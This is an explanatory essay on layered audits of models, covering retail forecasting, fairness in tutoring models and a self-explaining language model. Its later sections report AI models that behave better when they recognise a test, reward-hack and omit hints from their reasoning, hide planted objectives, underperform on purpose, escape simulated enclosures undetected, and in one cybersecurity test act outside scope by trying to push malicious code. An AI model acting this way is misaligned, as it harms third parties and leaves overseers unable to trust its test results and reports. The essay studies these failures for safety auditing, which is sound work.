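The error matters less for choosing which promotions to keep than for ordering stock. When Iyer used the reported lifts to choose which half of the planned product-weeks to keep, that half captured more than 99% of the lift of the best possible half. But if a merchant had ordered stock according to those lifts, the errors would have added up to 44% to 48% of the true lift. Much of that error has another cause, since it was already 34% to 35% when merchants promoted at random.

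The world model also overstated the lift in all eight variations of the generated shops, with estimates 1.23 to 1.42 times the true value. The factor was 1.33 when merchants' habit of promoting in busy weeks was at its original strength, and 1.23 both when the habit was half as strong and when it was 50% stronger, so the overstatement did not grow steadily with the habit. Iyer trained only one copy of the world model for each variation, so the direction of the error is better established than its size.

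### Temporary cuts and lasting price changes

The world model made a larger mistake about lasting price changes. Its forecasts implied an elasticity of about −2.4 when merchants promoted at random and between −3.1 and −3.3 when they promoted in busy weeks, which is 4.7 to 6.5 times the true value of −0.5. These responses are close to or stronger than the response to a temporary cut, and most of the price changes in the training data were temporary.

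Suppose a merchant considers a lasting price rise of 10%. At the true elasticity, the shop would sell about 5% fewer units and its revenue would rise by about 5%. The world model predicts that the shop would sell 20% to 27% fewer units and that its revenue would fall by 12% to 19%. A merchant who trusted the model would reject a price rise that would have increased revenue.

Only the measured-cause check exposed this mistake. It used difference in differences, which takes the change in sales at shops with a new price and subtracts the change over the same weeks at similar shops without one. The estimated elasticities were −0.73 and −0.74 in the two versions of the data. These estimates were imprecise, but they still ruled out the world model's response in both. LightGBM, whose inputs include each product's recent prices, gave −0.64 and −0.70.

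This check relied on only six price changes, so it could detect a price response several times too large but could not reliably detect when a model had no price response. In the second version of the data, the 95% interval ran from −1.90 to 0.41, which includes zero, so the check also passed the models that had learned nothing about price.

None of the eight checks detected that the effect of promotions was overstated. Comparing it with a measured effect, for example from a trial that ran promotions in randomly chosen weeks, might have revealed the error, but public retail data do not include such a measurement.

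### Why the randomisation check failed

The randomisation check comes from Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks for heat maps. Iyer randomised parts of the world model and compared the new lifts with the original ones. Under Iyer's rule, their rank correlation should be less than 0.5. When Iyer randomised the part that calculates the lift, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.82. Even with every part randomised, they ranged from 0.44 to 0.70. Some sound models failed the check and some faulty ones passed.

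This happens because the model calculates lift by multiplying the baseline by a factor. The factor always equals 1 when nothing is planned, so even a network with random weights shows no lift in those weeks. A product that sells 1,000 units a week will also tend to have a larger lift in units than one that sells 10, almost regardless of the factor. Much of the ranking therefore comes from the design of the model and the size of the product.

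Comparing lifts as percentages of the baseline might work better, but Iyer did not test this. Iyer kept the randomisation check in the planned count of passes but stopped treating it as evidence about the explanations. Without the generated shops, an auditor might have concluded that a sound model's explanation was unrelated to what the model had learned.

### The same checks on real sales

Iyer then ran the checks on world models trained on nine sets of real sales data. The models forecast well but failed the price-direction check on all but one set. In data from Dominick's Finer Foods, a Chicago supermarket chain, a deeper price cut lowered the sales forecast in 29% to 83% of the steps tested, depending on the product category. No accuracy score had revealed this fault, but a merchant who used the model to set prices would run into it immediately.

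The result of the construction check depended heavily on how "nothing planned" was defined. When Iyer used each model's own definition, baseline and lift added up correctly in all 48 periods tested. Under the audit's definition, which uses a different rule to find a product's regular price, they added up correctly in only five.

The real data gave only a weak test of the models' response to lasting price changes. Dominick's deliberately changed prices in some shops in the early 1990s, but the public files do not record which shops or when. Iyer searched for shops whose regular prices differed from their neighbours' for at least 12 weeks, and found 38 usable cases. The estimated elasticity over the first eight weeks was −0.33 (95% interval −0.68 to 0.01). The world model gave −0.73 and LightGBM gave −0.63, both about twice the estimate.

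However, Iyer got a similar estimate, −0.26, after moving the start dates back 26 weeks, to a time when the prices had not changed and there should have been no effect. Prices had also often begun to move before the start dates that Iyer's search detected. The world model and LightGBM gave similar answers, so the large error from the generated shops did not clearly reappear. A retailer could run a much better test by choosing shops at random and recording when their prices changed.

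### Does a lack of correlation show that the layers differ?

Iyer also compared accuracy with the number of checks passed, across 703 configurations of the forecasting models. The rank correlation was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.05. The correlation could be this low because accuracy and the checks measure different properties, or because passing a check is mostly luck.

Some of the checks in the count look uninformative. The randomisation check had already failed in the generated shops, and the construction check partly measured a difference between two definitions. Checks can also cancel each other out. In an earlier audit of development versions, models that agreed better with sales tended to have lower forecasting errors, but so did models with larger construction discrepancies, and models whose copies agreed more closely tended to have higher errors. The total number of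 passes was only weakly related to error, which is another reason not to combine the checks.

In the generated shops, models that passed more checks tended to rank the true lifts better, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 14 models that Iyer trained there. The correlation between the share of checks passed and how close a model's predicted lifts were to the true sizes was −0.27, which is compatible with no relation in so few models. Passing more checks was therefore a good sign when choosing which promotions to run, but not when deciding how much stock to order.

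The best evidence that accuracy can improve without structure improving comes from the two versions of the generated data, where forecasts improved while the lifts became less correct. The correlation of 0.02 supports only the narrower conclusion that a developer who picked the most accurate of these configurations had no reason to expect it to pass more checks. It cannot show whether more accurate models gave more correct explanations, because nobody knows the true lifts in the real data.

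### Hiding a gap between groups of pupils

In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) divide their audit into structure, prediction and policy. They study models for tutoring programs, which use predictions about pupils to choose exercises or offer help. Some developers try to make these models fairer by removing information that distinguishes two groups, such as pupils from poorer and richer families.

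At the structure level, the auditor checks whether the removal had the effect its mathematics implies, which is a narrower question than whether the model matches the causes of learning. At the prediction level, the auditor compares the model's outputs with what pupils went on to do, and at the policy level, the auditor examines what happens to pupils when a tutor acts on those outputs.

In data from Eedi, a maths learning platform, disadvantaged pupils scored 0.085 lower than others on a measure of recent correct answers that runs from 0 to 1. The original model predicted roughly this gap. After the removal, the model predicted that disadvantaged pupils would score 0.0005 higher than others. The removal had worked as designed, but the pupils' results had not changed, so the new predictions were wrong. A tutor that offered help when predicted success was low would then offer less help to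 the pupils who were behind.

The model's overall error also grew, but the size of the increase depended on which weeks were counted. Hounzinhin and colleagues used Open University data to predict each student's average score so far. In weeks when a new score arrived, the error after the removal was 1.5 to 1.7 times the original model's. In other weeks it was 60 to 96 times as large, because the original model only had to repeat the previous average. The error averaged over all weeks therefore reflected how well the model repeated an unchanged average more than how well it predicted changes in students' averages.

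They also derive the smallest possible cost of removing the average gap from the best predictor that does not use group membership directly. The extra mean squared error is at least

p₀ · p₁ · Δ² / R²

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the two groups, Δ is the gap that the best predictor shows, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the predictor's inputs explain. If the groups are equal in size, the gap is 0.1 and R² is 0.05, the extra error is at least 0.25 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.05. That is large for predictions about right and wrong answers, where always predicting 50% gives a mean squared error of 0.25.

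An auditor must estimate how much a particular correction reduces predictive accuracy. Hounzinhin and colleagues fitted the correction on one set of pupils, estimated the reduction on another set, and then tested both the estimate and the correction on new classes. They repeated this on five splits of the Eedi data. The measured reduction averaged 0.021 and fell within the predicted range every time, though the range was one to two times as wide as the reduction itself. In four of the five splits, the correction still removed most of the gap in the new classes.

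The audit can also return no estimate. This happened every time on data from new schools in ASSISTments, another tutoring system, because the information about group membership was too weak. A missing estimate does not mean there was no gap, so an auditor should not count it as a pass.

Auditing at the policy level can reveal faults that accurate predictions would not prevent. Hounzinhin and colleagues simulated a tutor that aimed to narrow the gap in an artificial measure of disparity. The tutor narrowed that gap but widened the gap in knowledge by 0.09 to 0.28. When they aimed it at knowledge instead, and required that neither group's predicted average fall, the gap in knowledge shrank by 0.10 to 0.18, though this took 9% to 14% more help. They wrote the rules of the simulation themselves, so the results show what can go wrong with a poorly chosen target but not how much real pupils would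 gain or lose.

### Explanations that add up but give the wrong advice

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, trained a small language model to estimate how much an advanced maths course would raise a student's chance of going to college, explain the estimate and recommend whether to take the course. It learned from a "mentor", a statistical model whose estimates they had broken down into contributions from different factors. Their audit asks four questions:

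1. Do the numbers in the explanation add up and match the breakdown it describes?
2. Does the explanation name the factors that matter?
3. Does the recommendation match the right one?
4. How often does the model recommend a course of action to people it would harm?

For 1,834 American students whose records the language model had not seen, 98.8% of the explanations passed the audit of their numbers and wording. The most important factor matched the mentor's for 80.6% of students. The recommendation matched for 98.1%, but only because the language model recommended the course to every student, including the 34 whom the mentor had advised against it.

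Checking that a breakdown adds up to the estimate is a weak test, because a leftover term covers whatever the other terms miss and can make the sum correct for any set of contributions. For one student, the breakdown started from an average effect of 0.2289 and added five contributions and a leftover of 0.0201 to reach the estimate of 0.2150. The audit also compares the language model's explanation with a breakdown that the same model wrote, so a pass shows that its text is consistent but doesn't show that the network calculated the estimate that way. An interchange intervention inside the network would be a more direct test.

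The real data cannot show whether the 34 students would have been harmed, because the mentor may have been wrong about them. Pan and colleagues therefore simulated students for whom they knew the true effect of a treatment. One mentor received the true effects, and the other estimated them from data. The table shows how many of the students whom the treatment would harm were advised to take it.

| Share of students who benefit | Mentor's information | Harmed students advised to take the treatment by the mentor | By the language model |
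|---|---|---|---|
| 97.1% | True effects | 0% | 28.9% |
| 97.1% | Estimates | 92.6% | 100% |
| 72.5% | True effects | 0% | 2.8% |
| 72.5% | Estimates | 38.6% | 36.5% |

In all four cases, the numbers in more than 99% of the language model's explanations matched its own breakdown. Comparing the two mentors shows that most of the bad advice began with the mentor's estimates, so improving the language model's explanations would not have prevented it. But when harm was rare, the language model also added errors of its own, even if it had learned from the true effects.

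### Who chooses the thresholds?

A reasonable objection is that an audit's result depends on where the auditor sets the thresholds. Setting them in advance stops the auditor from adjusting them to suit the results, but they may still be arbitrary. For example, nothing about shopping justifies accepting a rank correlation of 0.5 between two models but rejecting one of 0.49.

Not all of these audits met even the first standard. Hounzinhin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose several thresholds after seeing earlier results. They did test the effect of one threshold, the maximum uncertainty allowed for the audit to report a cost estimate. In simulated data, changing or removing this limit affected how often the audit produced an estimate, but not how often the estimated range contained the true cost.

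They also recommend setting a margin beyond which an error is large enough to matter. In their example, the predicted gap between groups may be wrong by 0.01 or by 10% of the observed gap, whichever is larger. For the Eedi gap of 0.085, the margin is 0.01, and the model that hid the gap missed by more than eight times that much. A result is inconclusive if the data are too imprecise to show whether the error exceeds the margin. In 18 tests on real data, the errors of the models that hid the gap exceeded the margin in 14, and the results were inconclusive in the other four.

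An error margin is easier to defend when it is based on the decision people will use the explanation to make, so the auditor needs to know that use before setting the margin. In the generated shops, a merchant could use lifts that were 40% too high to rank promotions, but not to order stock.

### How much access, data and computing power does an audit need?

Layered audits take more work than a single accuracy score, but some layers require little computation. A persistence baseline requires running the model once more without its predictor. Iyer trained all the world models for the main study of generated shops in 69 minutes on an ordinary two-core processor. Other checks require data the auditor lacks, or access to a model's internal workings, which its developer may refuse.

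Goyal, Cen and Ho studied how far access, data and compute can replace one another in audits (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, November 2026). They trained small networks as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries or examples it had, and how large it was.

In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large auditing network, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

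Access mattered much more when the auditor had to detect a dishonest developer, who answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Seeing the numerical score behind each answer raised its AUC by 0.08 on average. Access to the last internal layer added another 0.06, and access to the layer closest to the input added 0.05.

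The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one internal layer raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one internal layer and 100 example conversations, the AUC was 0.92. Without internal access, it was slightly lower, at 0.90, even with 3,000 conversations. With one internal layer and 3,000 conversations, it was 0.98.

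A detector that scores well on the auditor's own examples may do worse on new ones. With the most data and full access, the lie detectors had an average AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. On average, more training data made detectors with internal access slightly worse on the other kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these detectors learned details specific to one kind of lie. The lie detector is also a learned model, so its accuracy score needs the same scrutiny as that of the model it audits.

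Their charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the auditors look somewhat better than a typical run would. The first two tasks also used very small models. The amounts may therefore differ for other audits, but the results are a good reason to set access requirements separately for each layer. An auditor can test the direction of a shop's price response by submitting altered plans, without seeing the model's weights, but needs access to the weights to randomise them. Measuring how shoppers respond to a lasting price change requires shops willing to change their prices, however much access the auditor has to the model.

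## Are good test results enough for language models that can recognise a test?

Developers test a language model that writes code or carries out tasks on a computer by putting it in many invented situations, such as a coding task that is easiest to finish by cheating, and counting how often it misbehaves. They use this count as they would use forecast error for a sales model, because the language model has no single outcome to forecast.

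Like forecast error, a language model's test score is a good guide to its behaviour in later use only if the tests resemble that use. Nothing in a sales model's input marks a row as test data, but a language model's input describes its whole situation, and invented situations often have recognisable features, such as an oddly convenient chance to misbehave. If a model behaves better when those features are present, its score will overstate how well it behaves in use. Running more tests of the same kind will not reveal this, just as more X-rays of patients in their usual postures could not separate the effects of posture from those of disease.

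### What the 96% figure means

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) describes tests that this government research body runs on new models before their release. One of the models tested was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend, it considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

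The figure is a serious problem if that test is meant to be a sample of ordinary behaviour. In 1,000 runs, only about 40 would show what the model does when the possibility of a test does not come up, and those 40 may be unusual in other ways.

But a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and neither implies that it acted differently as a result. The figure also lacks a comparison with ordinary use. If the model raised the same possibility in 96% of its conversations with real customers, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from ordinary use.

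*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) summarises what Anthropic found in earlier Claude models using a tool that translates a network's internal activity into text. The activity suggested that the models recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to share them. Recognition in those models therefore tracked whether they were in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that what matters is whether signs of a test affect a model's behaviour, which doesn't require the model to be "aware" in any philosophical sense.

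### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A direct way to find out is to keep the task fixed and change only the signs that it is a test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. It used an environment built to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut, and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

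| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took it with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The added line removed about four-fifths of the cheating by Fable 5.2, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5.2, but had little effect on Fable 5.2's predecessor. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may have worked partly as a hint that somebody disapproves of shortcuts, which would reduce cheating even in a model that doesn't tend to treat tests differently. But Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line. If so, recognition has a larger effect than the table shows.

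OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research had earlier found a similar effect in models trained not to scheme, that is, not to pursue a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. In OpenAI's o3, the training cut covert actions in tests from 13% of cases to 0.4%. But it also made the models mention more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and rarer when they introduced it. Part of the improvement therefore came from recognising tests, though the experiments do not show how much of it would remain in ordinary use.

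Anthropic has published a related measurement for Mythos 5.2, but without estimating how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. An automated investigator examined the model's internal activity in each audit transcript, and a judge model scored whether recognition of a test had shaped a real choice. It scored 43% of transcripts this way, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that readers of Anthropic's safety report cannot tell whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. The complaint is fair, because correcting a test score for recognition requires both the direction and the size of the change.

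Models don't always behave better when they think they are being tested. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with a live internet connection, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of those runs, it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone uninvolved in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

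Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to discount misbehaviour in a test just because the model thought nothing was real. The incident supports this advice, since the same reasoning accompanied an attack on a real person. If a model suspects a test, its good behaviour deserves more doubt than its bad behaviour. Newer models behaved better in the recreated exercise, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or recognition of the test explains the improvement.

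### Does written reasoning report what the model used?

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If that text faithfully explained the model's behaviour, an auditor could read it to find out whether the model had behaved well only because it suspected a test.

In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The hint might be a user's suggestion, or an answer key that the model had supposedly obtained without permission. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention the hint. They corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

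When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time; DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The accounts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The researchers also trained models in six environments where a planted flaw let the models earn reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

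These hints were easy to use because a model could copy the answer without working anything out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment later that year with hints that required calculation, and the models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used the hints. A model that needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer has to include the relevant steps in the text. Partly for this reason, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, while warning that the method misses some cases and that its usefulness may be fragile.

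Results from 2026 suggest that models need the working space less than before. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only what models can do on instruction, so the result doesn't show how often they leave things out unprompted.

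In another AISI test, the monitor saw a model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest of several simulated enclosures, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

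In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that predicted text better before any further training could solve more problems without written steps. Some changes in network design also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase its ability to control what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would work, but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

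Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, as measured by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Monitoring improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful, and monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses from models without this damage. But reasoning can be informative about an answer without showing what caused it. Reasoning that ends with "so the answer is B" predicts the output even if the model chose B because of a hint that the reasoning never mentions. Repeating the hint experiment on models trained this way would show whether the method also makes reasoning more faithful to the causes of an answer.

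### A search for a planted objective

If a model's behaviour in tests and its written reasoning are both unreliable, an auditor might look at its training data or internal activity. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much this helps. They had planted the objective themselves, so they knew the correct answer.

The researchers began with invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in the reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was to give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it did not belong. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit 47 of the biases, and it also exploited the other five without being trained to. This indicated that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, not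 just 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

| Teams | Access | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's weights and its training data | All three |
| One | Conversations with the model only | No |

The successful teams talked to the model to find odd behaviour, searched its training data for related text, and in some cases examined its internal activity with sparse autoencoders. The training data was important to all three teams because it contained the invented documents that described the biases.

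The exercise shows that a model's aim can stay hidden from a capable team that can only talk to it, and that records of its training can expose that aim. The three successful teams received weights and data together, so we cannot tell what either would have achieved alone or credit the success to looking inside the network. A single failure is also not much evidence that conversation is never enough. In later work on the same model, investigators who knew the answer drew out information about the objective with some ways of questioning it. A real auditor would probably have a harder time than the teams in the exercise, since a fault that arose by accident may have no documents describing it.

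### Should behaviour or internal evidence anchor an audit?

Vishwarupe and colleagues think an audit should rest on measured behaviour, with internal evidence as support. They define the evaluation differential for a given behaviour as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is its rate in test-like conditions and P_D is its rate when the same tasks look like ordinary use. An average over both conditions cannot reveal the difference. A model that behaves well in every test and badly in every ordinary case has an average of 50% if the two are equally common, and so does a model that behaves well half the time in both.

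How much a differential (the rate in tests minus the rate in use) matters depends on what has been claimed. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, and the claim is false, even though the test result seemed to support it.

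| Type of claim | Example | What remains if tests and use differ |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can carry out this attack | The claim holds for the conditions tested |
| Rate | The model schemes in 5% of uses | At most a limit on one side, if the direction of the difference is known |
| Threshold | The model schemes in at most 10% of uses | Nothing about use, if the difference is large enough to cross the threshold |

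Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the claim as weakened until someone can measure the differential. To measure it, an auditor writes versions of the test tasks that look like ordinary work and checks whether independent raters can tell the two apart. The auditor then runs both versions on the same model and removes suspicious cues one at a time to see which matter. The result is a narrower claim printed beside the original.

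They put behaviour first for two main reasons. The first is that safety claims are about what a model does, and a network can represent that it is in a test without acting on it. In the test of destructive coding, for example, nobody had measured whether the model was more destructive when the signs of a test were missing. The second is that outsiders can measure behaviour by querying a model, while internal evidence usually depends on the developer's cooperation. An audit built around internal evidence would let the developer control what the auditor could find.

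The case for internal evidence is that behaviour may mislead even in a careful comparison. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months, because models do more of their problem-solving without showing it in their written reasoning and because investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Reading outputs and stated reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems than it used to.

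This matters for the evaluation differential itself, because the auditor's imitation of ordinary use is another test. Suppose the model in the worked example schemes in 25% of cases when it suspects nothing and 5% when it suspects a test, and that it sees through the imitation 90% of the time. The auditor will measure a rate of

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%

and will approve the claim that the rate in use is at most 10%. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that a model may detect features that human raters miss. Internal evidence could help here, by indicating whether the network treats the imitation as a test. Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising tests and see what the model does, much as they intervene on a network to check other explanations. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it misbehaved more often in some tests.

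The two positions are closer than they look. A safety claim has to be about behaviour, but an auditor who measures only behaviour cannot be sure that the model did not recognise the ordinary-looking condition as a test. The practical difficulty is how far to trust the tools for examining a model's internals. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text to help monitor its models in use, but that they are not reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. Vishwarupe and colleagues' method is also unproven, since they have applied it only to published reports of past tests and not in a new audit. They add that if the developer alone decides what counts as ordinary use, the audit could confirm whatever the developer already wanted to claim.

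### Low risk because of limited ability

During 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the new rating and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the longer argument and lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

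METR reviewed that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found its report far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

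An argument from limited ability doesn't depend on a model behaving well in tests, but it does depend on tests of what the model can do, and a model could perform below its ability on those. AISI studied this in 2025 with another known-answer exercise, in which one group trained some models to underperform and another group tried to identify them. The second group could not identify them reliably from either their behaviour or their internal activity. Further training on a single correct example consistently restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

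That ambiguity does little harm when setting an upper limit on ability, because the evaluator can use the higher score. Evaluators have no equivalent way to train a model to show how it would behave unobserved, so ability is the firmer basis for judging that risk is low. But that basis weakens with each more capable model. METR's judgement applied to the models of July 2026, and by December Lindsey was reporting that Mythos 5.2 could solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning.
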